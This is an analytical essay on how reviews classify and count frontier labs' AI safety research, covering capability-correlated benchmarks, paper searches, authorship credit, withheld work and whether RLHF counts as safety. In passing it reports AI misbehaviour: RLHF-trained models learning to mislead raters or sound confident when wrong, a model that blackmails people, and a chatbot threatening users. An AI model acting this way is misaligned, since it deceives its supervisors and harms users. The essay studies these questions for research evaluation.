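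where *c* is the confidence that the model states, *p* is the share of answers at that confidence that turn out to be right, and E means the average over all answers. The first term is the calibration error, and the second shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Take a model that is 70% confident in every answer and right 70% of the time, and another that is 95% confident and right 95% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. But the first has a Brier score of 0.21 and the second has one of about 0.05, where lower is better. Someone who compared the two models on this score would report better calibration when only accuracy had improved.

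Ren and colleagues also criticise Google DeepMind for reporting results on part of BBQ, a test for social bias, as a safety measure for its Gemma models. The results were for questions whose answer is clear from the context. BBQ's creators included these as a contrast to the ambiguous questions that test for bias, and models' scores on the clear questions correlate 76.8% with capability.

All these figures describe models from 2024 or earlier, which are now far behind the best models, and the correlations may have changed. *Safetywashing* recommends rechecking the correlations as training methods change. ANLI, for instance, may have measured something distinct in earlier models before it became a test of general ability.

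Ren and colleagues define AI safety as research goals that are "empirically separable from generic capabilities advancements", so a topic stops being safety research once ordinary scaling starts to solve it. That makes sense for someone choosing what to work on next. But a reviewer who counts five years of papers would have to decide whether to judge each one by its topic's correlation with capabilities when it was published or by the correlation today. The reviewer could find a decline in safety research that came only from changes in those correlations.

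### What a correlation across models leaves out

The main objection to using these results in a review is that they describe benchmarks, while a reviewer has to classify papers. Suppose a team applies a new training method to a model, which then repeats fewer misconceptions on TruthfulQA with no change in its general ability. The team has improved safety without improving capabilities, but the benchmark's correlation across models is still 81%, because that figure reflects how the models differ from one another, not what the new method did.

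Ren and colleagues accept part of this, saying that the Brier score may be a fair way to compare calibration techniques on a single model. But they argue that researchers don't reliably keep to such comparisons. For example, researchers studying how well image classifiers handle corrupted pictures at first used measures that controlled for general ability, but later drifted to measures that did not. This is a good reason to design better benchmarks, but it is less persuasive as a rule for classifying papers, because a reviewer can read a paper and see whether its authors held the model constant.

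The verdict on scalable oversight has a similar weakness. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, and its creators made them difficult so that researchers could test whether human experts can get truthful answers from a system that knows more than they do. A more capable model will answer more of the questions correctly, but a reviewer can learn little from that about a supervision experiment that uses them. Ren and colleagues go further and say that many oversight methods tend to be repackaged ways of improving capabilities. That may be true of some, but the correlation between GPQA scores and capabilities doesn't establish it.

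The team acknowledges that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good either. A benchmark that graded models by coin toss would have almost no correlation with capability.

Finally, the method needs benchmarks. *Safetywashing* doesn't cover transparency (the broader field that includes interpretability), anomaly detection or hidden triggers planted in models, because these areas lacked well-established benchmarks. It therefore gives no score for mechanistic interpretability, the second-largest category in the IAPS review.

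The per-method comparison that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend avoids the first objection and is the better guide for reviewers who have time to read whole papers. It still fails when a paper doesn't report its method's effect on general capabilities, and it is little use for papers that introduce no method, such as theoretical arguments or tests for dangerous knowledge. Reviewers can't apply it in a large review that uses only titles and abstracts.

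### Whether the company would do the work anyway

Funders often care more about whether research needs their money than about what kind of research it is, so whoever writes the inclusion rule may be tempted to exclude any work a company would do for profit.

Delaney and colleagues counted a paper if it was relevant to safety, whatever the company stood to gain from it. In a separate analysis, they examined the incentives for each research area. That analysis corrects for unpublished work and may also help predict what companies will do next.

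The separation also makes sense because the count was meant to show funders what companies already do. If the count had excluded everything that companies have a commercial reason to do, the busiest areas would have looked empty, and a funder might have paid for work that was already under way.

Incentives are also hard to assign to single papers because techniques in the same category can face quite different incentives. Within research on human feedback, the IAPS authors expect companies to favour RLHF and its close relatives over debate, a technique years from practical use in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. The authors also left out the values of the companies' leaders. All three companies were founded partly to reduce large-scale risks from AI, but it is unclear how that affects their choice of research, and it may matter less as the financial stakes rise.

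Riedel and Deibel's rule for their database does depend on whether someone would have written the paper anyway. The commenter who disputed the rule thought that most papers from DeepMind and from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university research group, would fail it if the compilers applied it strictly. The commenter said that other researchers would probably have produced similar work within about three years, but that it seemed unreasonable to demand that a paper be irreplaceable.

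The commercial test and the capabilities test can also produce opposite results. In Ren and colleagues' data, resistance to jailbreaks doesn't rise with general capability, so work on it counts as distinct safety work under the capabilities test. But companies have obvious commercial reasons to make their products robust. Delaney and colleagues note that Microsoft's reputation suffered when its Bing chatbot threatened users soon after launch.

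A company that is willing to do safety research may not do it well. Regulators increasingly expect safety evaluations, which gives companies a reason to develop them but also to make them easy to pass. The IAPS researchers therefore think governments and philanthropists should consider supporting evaluations, however much companies do themselves. A rule that excluded profitable research would leave out these papers, which may most need an outside check.

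It makes more sense to record the commercial incentive, and any doubt about how to classify a paper, in separate columns. Riedel and Deibel tagged borderline papers as ambiguous and kept many rejected papers in their library with a label, so that they or others could reconsider them.

### Interpretability under each test

The four tests can give very different results for mechanistic interpretability. On the safety side, Delaney and colleagues cite Templeton and colleagues (2024), who extracted "features" from a medium-sized language model, meaning they found where it stores particular concepts, including unsafe code, bias, deception and power-seeking. Templeton and colleagues could change the model's behaviour by turning features up or down, but they acknowledged that their results showed only that the approach could plausibly be useful for safety. On the capabilities side, Delaney and colleagues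 cite Poli and colleagues (2023) when they argue that understanding models better makes it easier to design more useful ones.

Judged by motive, the feature paper looks like safety research, because someone worried about advanced AI would look for deception and power-seeking. But someone without that worry might also have written it. An engineer who wants a coding assistant to produce fewer bugs would also like to know where the model stores the concept of unsafe code. Riedel and Deibel describe the interpretability of deep learning as borderline because of its links to nearer-term concerns. To count as safety research, a paper on designing better models would need some sign that safety had prompted it.

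The feature paper easily passes a content test. Delaney and colleagues use it to illustrate how interpretability might reduce large-scale risks. A reviewer who counts every paper that studies the inside of a model might also include design work like that of Poli and colleagues, but one who looks at the result would exclude it because what it achieves is a more useful model. Judging by the result is better, because otherwise any engineer who looks inside a network to improve it would be doing safety research.

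The effect on capabilities is harder to judge because there is no correlation to consult, so a reviewer has to use the comparison that Hendrycks and Mazeika propose. Finding features does not change the model, which suggests no immediate gain in capability, and a reviewer could check whether turning the features up or down makes the model better at ordinary tasks. Any larger gain would come later, if another team used the findings to build a stronger system. A reviewer who judged each paper separately would pass the first team's paper and fail the second's, even if the second team could not have succeeded without the first. Holding the first team responsible would mean tracing its influence for years, and most basic discoveries about neural networks would probably be classified as capabilities research. A reviewer counting published papers can realistically use only the immediate effect.

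Delaney and colleagues find that companies have mixed commercial incentives to do interpretability research. Few customers will notice progress, but it may impress the technical people whom companies want to hire. A company that understands its models would benefit from rules requiring AI decisions to be explainable, though companies may also fear that better tools would bring such rules sooner. The economic benefits could be large. They also wonder whether the number of papers reflects the values and history of one company, since Anthropic produced 12 of the 17 papers they count (they list 19 elsewhere, so one figure must be wrong). If the number does reflect this, company research on interpretability depends heavily on Anthropic's choices, and a funder could not safely assume that other labs would replace Anthropic's work.

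## Gathering the papers and crediting them to a lab

The IAPS review credits Anthropic with 12 of its 17 interpretability papers, but those totals include only papers the reviewers found. No single place lists everything a frontier lab publishes. Researchers publish work on the company's website, on arXiv (a server where people share papers before or instead of peer review), at conferences, on team blogs and on public forums, and the mix differs from lab to lab. A reviewer who searches only some of these places will undercount papers from labs that favour the others.

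### Where the reviews looked

Delaney and colleagues went through the posts on the three companies' websites by hand, looking for links to relevant research. They also used a program to collect arXiv papers from the period if the title contained certain safety-related terms and the first author listed one of the companies as an affiliation, and then read through the results. The first version of the review reported only 61 papers because a fault in their code dropped some of the 80 that belonged in the count.

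The website search finds only papers the company has chosen to link to, and the title search finds only papers with an expected word in the title. Together they miss papers that meet neither condition, and there is no reason to think such papers are equally common at all three labs.

Strauss and colleagues started with OpenAlex, an open database of research papers and their citations. They searched it for papers that had an author at one of the eleven institutions in their study and mentioned terms such as "language model", "GPT", "transformer" or "foundation model" in the title or abstract. OpenAlex had no Anthropic papers, so relying on it alone would have left out the company best known for safety research. Strauss and colleagues therefore scraped Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites and added the IAPS data on those two companies.

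This fix was clearly better than leaving Anthropic out, but it held the companies' papers to different standards. Strauss and colleagues treated all research on Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, including research blog posts, as generative AI research, while a DeepMind paper had to contain one of the search terms. If Anthropic and DeepMind each published work on why game-playing agents seek power, without mentioning language models, only Anthropic's would enter the corpus.

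### The missing DeepMind papers

Arthur Conmy, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, checked the IAPS data on the one area Conmy knew well. On LessWrong, where Stein-Perlman (2024), in *IAPS*, had linked to the review, Conmy wrote that the data missed about half of DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability output from the period. When Oscar Delaney asked for examples, Conmy listed three papers and two blog posts, plus two more papers that would qualify if the reviewers read "interpretability" as broadly as they had read "human feedback".

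One of the three is a good test of the search rules. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) improves a tool that breaks down the activity inside a language model into features, only a few of which are active at a time. The usual training method penalises strong features to keep the number of active ones low, which makes the tool underestimate their strength. The DeepMind team separated deciding which features are active from estimating their strength, and applied the penalty only to the first step. Their version needed half as many active features to reproduce the model's activity about equally well.

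That is clearly what the IAPS review means by mechanistic interpretability. But the title contains neither "interpretability" nor "safety", so a title search for such words would miss it. Delaney confirmed that most of the work on Conmy's list had been missed because the titles contained no search term and the company's website didn't link to it.

Searching abstracts as well as titles can still miss relevant papers. Strauss and colleagues searched both for a long list of safety words, including "interpretability", "alignment", "risk" and "bias". The abstract by Rajamanoharan and colleagues contains "interpretable" but not "interpretability". Its only other near match is "biases", which here means the systematic errors that the penalty causes. If the program accepted plurals, the paper would have passed the filter by accident. Otherwise, the filter would have excluded one of DeepMind's interpretability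 papers before any language model assessed it.

Delaney acknowledged the limitation but declined to add the papers, since adding them "would be somewhat ad hoc, and inconsistent between the companies". This is reasonable, because nobody from Anthropic or OpenAI had come forward with a similar list, and a correction for DeepMind alone might have replaced one bias with another. Still, the same search can be more accurate for one lab than for another. If one lab links to nearly all its papers and another to half of them, the search will miss a larger share of the second lab's papers.

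The omissions affect some of the review's results more than others. Adding Conmy's three main papers lowers Anthropic's share of the interpretability papers from 71% (12 of 17) to 60% (12 of 20), and adding all seven items lowers it to 50%. This makes it less plausible that company research on interpretability mostly reflects one lab's choices, though there may be missing Anthropic papers too. The ranking of research areas does not change. Adding all seven items to the 19 interpretability papers in the review's main results would raise the area's share of the corpus from 24% to 30%, still behind human feedback.

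To measure this error without correcting the data, a reviewer could ask one researcher at each lab for a complete list of the lab's papers on a single subject, then report what fraction of each list the search had found. Conmy's figure of about half is such an estimate for one subject at one company. Another commenter asked Delaney for a flowchart, common in systematic reviews, of how the team had gathered its papers. If the flowchart gave the number of papers from each source, readers could see how much each company's total depended on its own website.

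### What counts as a paper

Conmy's two blog posts raised a different problem, which was whether informal writing should count as a paper. The IAPS dataset included Anthropic's "Circuits Updates", its interpretability team's informal notes on work in progress. Conmy thought that DeepMind's posts on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, were of a similar standard. Delaney replied that the reviewers had included the Anthropic notes because Anthropic's website called them a paper, and that the reviewers preferred to defer to each company on what counts as one.

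Deferring saves the reviewers from many small disputes, and anyone can check the result. It also lets a company raise its count by relabelling its blog posts. Probably no company has done so to influence a think tank's count, but labs use the word "paper" differently, and here the lab that used it more freely got the higher number. If the count is meant to show who works on what, a rule about content would be better, for instance that an item must report a new result and explain how the researchers got it. Both the Anthropic notes and the DeepMind posts might then qualify.

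For Anthropic and OpenAI, Strauss and colleagues included research blog posts but excluded product promotions, posts that only repeated a paper, and system cards, the documents in which a company describes a new model and the tests it ran. System cards contain much of what labs disclose about safety testing, so excluding them leaves out a good deal of real work. But a company has to test each model it releases anyway, and a reviewer might not want to count every release as new research.

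The same work can exist in several versions. Strauss and colleagues removed duplicates by title, which fails when a blog post and a paper have different titles. They noticed that their data seemed to lack the 2022 paper in which Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to follow instructions with human feedback. Their data instead had an earlier version under another title, with no citations attached. This doesn't affect the number of papers, since the work appears once either way. But the missing version had about 13,000 citations, and including it would have raised the review's total of 17,709 citations for all of OpenAI's generative AI research by almost three quarters.

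Stein-Perlman complained more broadly that paper counts sometimes miss valuable research that never becomes a paper. Counts restricted to conferences miss the most. The makers of the conference tracker say that preprints, workshop papers, reports and blog posts make up a large part of safety work, and that their figures describe how far safety has entered mainstream machine learning rather than the safety field as a whole.

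### Finke's count and Anthropic's other blog

For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke used a program that read only the companies' own listings. This matters for the most surprising result, that safety's share of Anthropic's posts fell.

When Finke shared the count on LessWrong, a commenter pointed out that Anthropic's alignment researchers run a second blog, where many posts appear exclusively. Finke's program seemed to have collected posts only from the main research page. The commenter gave 15 examples from a list compiled by Claude, including *Subliminal Learning*, *Inoculation Prompting*, *Stress-testing model specs* and the findings of a joint alignment evaluation by Anthropic and OpenAI. One of the 15 was a set of fellowship announcements. The other 14 alone would enlarge Finke's sample of 86 Anthropic posts by about a sixth, and nearly all of them would count as safety.

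Most of these posts appear to date from 2025, so omitting them would distort the trend most in that year. In a hypothetical year when the main page had 40 posts and 12 were about safety, the share would be 30%, and adding 14 safety posts would raise it to 48%. Nobody has published the corrected curve, so the share may really have fallen. But we can't tell from Finke's data whether a company is doing relatively less safety research or has moved it to another web page. Finke accepted the criticism and planned a second version.

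A fair second version would have to look for similar outlets at the other companies. Conmy's list shows that DeepMind's interpretability team was posting on the Alignment Forum, but Finke's source for DeepMind was an index of papers.

Finke warned against comparing the three companies too closely. Being listed in DeepMind's paper index means less than being posted on the front of a company's website, and OpenAI seems to set a higher bar for its blog than Anthropic does. Finke thought that, of the three, DeepMind's share of safety papers was closest to the share of its researchers' time spent on safety.

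The samples are also small. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, or about six a year, so in an average year a single post accounts for about 17 percentage points. Finke fitted a smooth curve to reduce this noise and noted that the 90% confidence intervals for the companies overlapped or nearly did. It is hard to support any ranking of the three labs with these numbers, whether the popular one that puts Anthropic first or the more equal one Finke suggests.

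### Whom to credit

Different rules for crediting joint papers can give very different results. For example, a hypothetical paper might have four authors, with the first at Stanford, the second and third at Google DeepMind, and the fourth at Anthropic.

| Rule | Stanford | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | Sum of credits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First author | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Any author | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
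| Fractional authorship | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |

Depending on the rule, DeepMind gets credit for no paper, a whole paper or half a paper for the same work. If one of the DeepMind researchers had been listed first, the first-author rule would have given DeepMind all the credit and Stanford none, while the other two rules would have given the same results. Author order can be fairly arbitrary. Rajamanoharan and colleagues, for example, mark their first two authors as joint contributors. Both count for DeepMind, but when joint leaders work at different institutions, credit under the first-author rule depends on whose name comes first.

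Delaney and colleagues also accepted papers on a company's website, so they would credit DeepMind with the invented paper if DeepMind had linked to it, and otherwise ignore it. This rule includes collaborations that the company considers its own, but it makes the count depend on the website a second time.

The conference tracker shows how much the rule matters. Its makers used a language model to identify the organisation that led each safety paper, and they credited a company only if its own authors led the work. Google DeepMind has 42 papers under that rule, and 107 if every paper with a DeepMind author counts. Other organisations therefore led 65 of the 107, or about 60%. By the broader count, OpenAI has 74 papers and Anthropic has 51.

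DeepMind ranks third by number of papers led, behind MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors (48 papers), and Mila, an academic institute in Montreal (46). This ranking is not very reliable. The makers say their model applied a looser standard to non-corporate organisations than to companies when naming a paper's leader, so it credited Mila with some papers that Mila members had only co-written or mentored. They also credited fellowship programmes that appeared only in the acknowledgments. A paper by a MATS fellow with a DeepMind mentor would therefore be credited to MATS, although the idea and the supervision may have come from DeepMind. They estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations.

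The tracker covers only three conferences, so the counts of 107, 74 and 51 also don't show how the three labs rank in safety work. A lab that publishes mainly on its own website instead of through peer review will have a low count however much research it does. This probably applies to Anthropic, which has separate research sites.

Strauss and colleagues used fractional authorship for most of their analysis because many computer science papers have dozens of authors from several institutions. The adjustment reduces the number of university safety papers from 795 to 438 and the number of company ones from 383 to 255, so the ratio falls from 2.1 to 1 to 1.7 to 1. The university count falls by more (45%, compared with a third for the companies), apparently because university researchers write more of their papers with people outside the group. Safety's share of output changes little, rising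 from 15% to 17% for the companies and staying at about 12% for the universities, because the adjustment also reduces the count of other papers.

Fractional authorship also needs a rule for authors with two affiliations. Strauss and colleagues assigned each author to only one institution, picking from their eleven whenever possible. A doctoral student at Oxford who wrote a paper during an internship at DeepMind would count entirely toward DeepMind, because Oxford isn't among the eleven.

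Strauss and colleagues' unadjusted totals for the two groups, 795 and 383, add up to exactly 1,178, the stated number of safety papers. A paper with authors from both groups should count toward both totals, which would make the sum larger than the number of separate papers. Either there were no such papers, or the 1,178 counts some of them twice. The researchers report surprisingly little co-authorship between the two groups, but none at all would be hard to believe.

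The best rule depends on what the reader wants to know. A funder who wonders what a lab would do unprompted should probably look at the papers it led. Someone who wants to know whether anybody at the lab understands a subject can count every paper with an author from there. Fractional authorship suits totals across institutions because it counts no paper twice. None of these rules measures effort, since a paper by one Anthropic researcher and a paper by 40 each give Anthropic one credit. Finke suggested weighting papers by the number of authors, which would give the second paper 40 times the weight of the first. That would come closer to measuring resources, provided all 40 had done substantial work.

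### Where a lab begins and ends

Reviewers also disagree about which people belong to Google DeepMind. DeepMind was a separate research group inside Google until April 2023, when Google merged it with Google Brain. Delaney and colleagues counted only the original DeepMind before that date and the merged group afterwards. Conmy applied the same logic and left several interpretability papers by Google Research staff off the list of omissions.

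Strauss and colleagues combined everything that OpenAlex lists under "Google" or "DeepMind" as Google DeepMind. This group accounts for 969 of the five companies' 1,527 generative AI papers, or 63%, after the adjustment for authorship. Some of these papers have little to do with a frontier lab. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering in the whole database, and two of them are about moderating Google's advertisements. Their statements about "Corporate AI" are therefore largely statements about Google, and a shift in the interests of Google's product researchers could look like a shift across the industry.

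### How little the counts show about Meta

Two of the three counts that focus on labs exclude Meta. Delaney and colleagues chose the three companies they considered the leading developers, based on training run size, citations and chatbot quality, but acknowledged that Meta would qualify by some of these criteria. Finke left out companies without a convenient list of publications and added that these were less important.

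Strauss and colleagues include Meta but did not scrape its website, and they say that their sample probably understates company research as a result. They credit Meta with 64 generative AI papers over five years, after adjusting for authorship. OpenAI also has 64, but it is hard to compare the two companies' output from these counts because the researchers searched OpenAI's website and not Meta's. They also leave Meta out when they discuss how publication has changed over time.

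Meta's 64 papers cover all generative AI research. If safety made up the same share of them as it does across the five companies, Meta would have about 11 safety papers, spread over eight categories. With so few papers, a category could easily be empty even if Meta worked on every subject. This dataset therefore can't show whether Meta neglects a particular area of safety.

The Future of Life Institute's index uses broader evidence, including Meta's answers to a survey. In the July 2026 edition, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth but got an F for existential safety, the domain that includes published safety research. Finke called the index a much better version of the same exercise. It doesn't replace a count of Meta's papers, though, because the F also reflects Meta's strategy, internal monitoring and support for outside researchers.

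### Research that nobody outside can count

Even a perfect search would find only what the labs release. Delaney and colleagues list several reasons for withholding work. Dual-use research may help competitors, and some results may have implications for national security. There are also mundane reasons, such as researchers not wanting to write a paper. How much labs withhold varies by subject, since findings about a model's inner workings are less risky to publish than findings about defences.

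DeepMind is the best-known case of a lab publishing less. Strauss and colleagues found that its publications on generative AI fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and they cite an April 2025 *Financial Times* report that the company had slowed its research releases to keep a competitive edge. They think its shift from pure research towards the Gemini models also contributed. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke mentions safety researchers at DeepMind who reported more difficulty getting resources or permission to publish than people elsewhere, which suggests that the restrictions affect safety work too.

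The data may exaggerate the drop in publishing. Strauss and colleagues also saw notable declines at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which don't have commercial models to protect. Over the same two years, the number of papers accepted at the tracker's three conferences rose by about a third. It seems unlikely that leading universities were publishing less about language models in 2024, so part of the drop, including DeepMind's, may come from recent papers missing from the database.

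The Future of Life Institute has the same difficulty with companies' practices in general. Companies control what they disclose, so when one discloses little, it is hard to tell whether it is doing little or just not reporting what it does.

### Why a safety share can mislead

Unpublished work is a bigger problem when measuring safety's share of a lab's publications than when counting its safety papers. If a lab withholds some of its safety papers, the count is too low. The share could be too low or too high, because it also depends on how much other research the lab withholds.

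A commenter on Finke's post objected that the labs publish little of the work that makes their best language models more capable, though many still publish safety research, including some that is commercially useful. The commenter added that DeepMind also does a great deal of scientific research that is unrelated to Gemini and that it can publish freely. The commenter argued that people want to know how much of the work on frontier language models goes to safety, and that hardly anyone outside the labs can see the rest of that work.

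Let *S*, *C* and *O* be the amounts of safety, capabilities and other research that a lab does, and let *p*, *q* and *r* be the fractions of each that it publishes. Then safety's share of the lab's publications is

*pS* / (*pS* + *qC* + *rO*).

People usually have in mind the share *S* / (*S* + *C*). Suppose three labs each complete 20 safety projects and 80 capabilities projects, so this share is 20% for all three. Each publishes 16 of its safety projects.

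| Invented lab | Safety papers | Capabilities papers | Science papers | Safety's share of publications |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publishes half of its capabilities work | 16 | 40 | 0 | 29% |
| Publishes a tenth of its capabilities work | 16 | 8 | 0 | 67% |
| Publishes a tenth, and also has a large science division | 16 | 8 | 90 | 14% |

The most secretive lab without a science division looks by far the most devoted to safety. If a lab moved from the first row to the second over a few years, its safety share would rise steeply even if its research hadn't changed. This could explain the rise that Finke found at OpenAI. Finke suggested that Anthropic's capabilities researchers had started to post more, which would have the opposite effect.

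Finke replied that successful capabilities results should come out eventually, perhaps six months late. If they did, a review that stopped a year before the present would avoid most of the problem. The commenter answered that labs rarely share such results, though this varies by lab.

The science papers are easier to deal with. Finke had asked the classifying model to choose between safety, capabilities and other research, and then merged the last two. Someone with the classifications could leave out the "other" papers and divide the number of safety papers by the total number of safety and capabilities papers. The result would depend on how the model had classified the science papers. For example, it is hard to guess from a title whether the model had put a paper on protein structure under "other" or "capabilities". The denominator would still exclude unpublished capabilities work.

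The only way around that is to get the information from the companies. In April 2026, the Future of Life Institute sent nine companies a survey that included nine questions on safety practices, frameworks and teams. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.ai replied. The institute says it can't verify individual claims and has to assume official reports are true.

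## Training on human feedback

Delaney and colleagues placed 31 of the 80 papers in the IAPS review under "enhancing human feedback", by far their largest category. The papers range from work on the training used for ordinary chatbots to plans for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. A reviewer who counted none of these papers as safety research would reduce the total by 39%.

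### How the method works

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained software agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without showing the agents the score. They used three processes that ran at the same time.

1. People compare outputs. A contractor watched two clips of the agent's behaviour, each a second or two long, and chose the better one. The contractor could also call a tie or decline to compare them.

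2. A reward model learns their preferences. This is a separate neural network that scores behaviour, and training adjusts it until its scores predict the contractors' choices. If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the total scores of two clips, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂)).

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Chess rating systems convert the difference between two players' ratings into a chance of winning in much the same way.

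3. The agent trains against the reward model. Reinforcement learning adjusts the agent so that it earns the highest score it can from the model, which stands in for the person.

The stand-in for human judgment makes the method practical because people need to judge less than 1% of what the agent does. The team taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of human time, even though it is unclear how to write a scoring rule for a backflip.

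For a chatbot, people compare answers to the same prompt instead of comparing video clips. Developers usually penalise the model for drifting too far from its starting point. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) reports that language models often learn to produce nonsense without this penalty.

### From safety technique to product

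In the introduction to the paper that popularised training on human feedback, Christiano and colleagues gave a safety motive for the work. A system trained on a simple scoring rule often satisfies the rule without doing what people wanted, and they connected this problem to worries that AI systems' objectives would diverge from human values. They also hoped to make reinforcement learning work on many more tasks, so the paper was dual-use.

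Five years later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied it to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers and ranked the model's outputs. The result was InstructGPT. The contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time.

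The safety results were more mixed. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for a respectful response, but it was no less biased on two standard tests. When the prompt asked for toxic text, it was much more toxic than GPT-3. The researchers say its greatest limitation may be that it usually follows instructions even when that could cause harm, which is unsurprising because they had trained it to do what users ask.

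They nevertheless present the work as alignment research, meaning research on getting AI systems to act as people intend. They argue that RLHF is a building block in several proposals for controlling systems more capable than people, and that using it in a real product shows what works. The reinforcement learning for the largest model took less than 2% of the computing needed for GPT-3's original training. They conclude that, for their customers' tasks, investing in aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones. This safety argument is equally strong as a commercial one.

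They concede that by improving current systems they are "not directly facing" the problems that arise only with superhuman ones.

### Whether the research helped safety

By early 2023 ChatGPT had made RLHF famous, and people worried about AI risk were arguing over whether safety researchers should have developed it. Christiano defended the work. Before 2017, most researchers had thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so few took an interest in how it might eventually fail. A working version let people study those failures. More ambitious proposals, such as debate, need the same parts, especially a reward model that learns from a costly supervisor.

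Critics replied that RLHF had made AI more profitable and so sped up the development of dangerous systems. Christiano thought this effect was small, because he believed that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered to their business. One critic found this hard to believe after ChatGPT. The critic thought ChatGPT differed from GPT-3 in little except RLHF, and that it had perhaps drawn an extra $10 billion into AI. Christiano attributed ChatGPT's impact to its free, convenient chat interface and to the public not having noticed how good language models had already become.

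Christiano and the critic ended up closer than they had begun. The critic defined AI investment broadly, putting the total at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, and Christiano was willing to accept an increase of 2% to 5% on that basis. Christiano guessed that the release of ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, and the critic guessed eight to 16 weeks. Neither estimate separates the effect of RLHF from that of the rest of the product. A reviewer can't settle the disagreement by reading papers, and doesn't need to, because research can speed up AI and still be about safety.

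The other main criticism of RLHF is that it hides problems. A model that learns to please raters will stop doing things that look bad, but it may continue to do harmful things that look fine. Christiano answered that researchers can still train models without RLHF when they want to see the problems, and that if RLHF didn't exist, developers would have covered up the same problems with cruder fixes. RLHF also makes it easier to create realistic examples of a model misleading its supervisors, which researchers need in order to study this behavior.

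Casper and colleagues separate problems with RLHF that better practice could solve from "fundamental" ones that no version of RLHF can fully solve. One fundamental problem is that people judge difficult work poorly. In a study they cite, evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. Another is that people can be misled. The reward model learns what people approve of, so training encourages anything that wins approval, including sounding confident when wrong.

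Comparisons can mislead even when nobody intends to deceive. In an example from the survey, an evaluator always sees that one kind of action is worth 1. A second kind is worth 10, but the evaluator notices this only 40% of the time and otherwise scores it 0, so its average score is 4. The first kind still wins 60% of head-to-head comparisons, so training on them favours the worse action.

Casper and colleagues still consider RLHF useful as one layer of protection among several. Their post about the survey, *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*, more bluntly describes a "capabilities capture", in which RLHF's contribution to capabilities has become more prominent than its contribution to safety. *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) disputes that RLHF is a suitable method for AI safety, and extends the criticism to versions in which an AI gives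 the feedback.

Christiano made two concessions that matter more for classification than the estimates in weeks. The first was that researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF, because methods such as debate turned out to need models about a hundred times larger than he had expected. The second was that work on RLHF isn't automatically alignment research, and that researchers should explain which important failure their work addresses. Both Christiano and the critics therefore give a reviewer reason not to count a paper as safety research just because it uses RLHF.

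### What the reviews include

Delaney and colleagues define their category in two ways. In their summary table, they limit it to better uses of human preferences "in cases where people might struggle to give adequate feedback". In the results section, they describe it as research that improves the use of preference data, and give ordinary RLHF as a key technique. Under the first definition, a paper that made chatbot answers slightly more popular would not belong.

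Besides RLHF, the category covers techniques in which an AI system evaluates outputs in place of a person. It also covers debate, as well as iterated distillation and amplification, in which a person works with many copies of a trusted AI system. Developers train a stronger system to imitate the whole team, then repeat the process with the new system.

The review gives two reasons for developing these techniques: people will find it harder to evaluate AI outputs that they may not fully understand, and human feedback is slow and expensive to collect. Only the first is specific to safety, since a company that replaces paid raters with a model to save money may not make its product any safer.

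Conmy, the DeepMind researcher, also objected that the category took in "basically any post-training paper mentioning 'align'-ing anything". Post-training is whatever developers do to a model after the first, largest stage of training. The word "align" is broad enough to cover most of this work. Ouyang and colleagues count a model as misaligned with its users if its answers are "simply not helpful", and in that sense almost any improvement to a chatbot is alignment.

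The conference tracker counts alignment training and scalable oversight (supervising work that people can't fully check) separately, with 457 papers on the first and 164 on the second. Together they make up 27% of its safety papers. If the 31 IAPS papers divided in the same proportions, only about eight would be on oversight, fewer than the review's ten on robustness. Nobody has checked whether they do, and the tracker covers different years and places. But the example shows how a large category could contain relatively little work on the problem that defines it.

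Even with the tracker's categories, it is unclear which papers count as safety research, because "alignment training" could cover both a method for raising chatbot ratings and a study of why a model blackmails people.

### A question to ask of each paper

A reviewer could ask whether a paper addresses cases where people cannot judge the output, or only improves the ratings that people give. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* reports a similar distinction by a researcher known as Davidad, who considers "vanilla" RLHF, as in ChatGPT, insufficient for alignment but thinks RLHF may be useful as a building block in a larger plan.

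As with other dual-use papers, the classification usually depends on what the experiment measured. Researchers studying supervision that people can't provide unaided need a way to check whether the model was right without relying on the supervisor's opinion.

Work on weak-to-strong generalization clearly counts as safety research. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI had a language model evaluate a far more capable one, to simulate a future in which people must supervise systems more capable than themselves. Debate counts for the same reason. OpenAI's earlier research on summarising whole books also counts, because people find it hard to evaluate such summaries directly. InstructGPT does not count, because its main result is a preference rating on everyday tasks.

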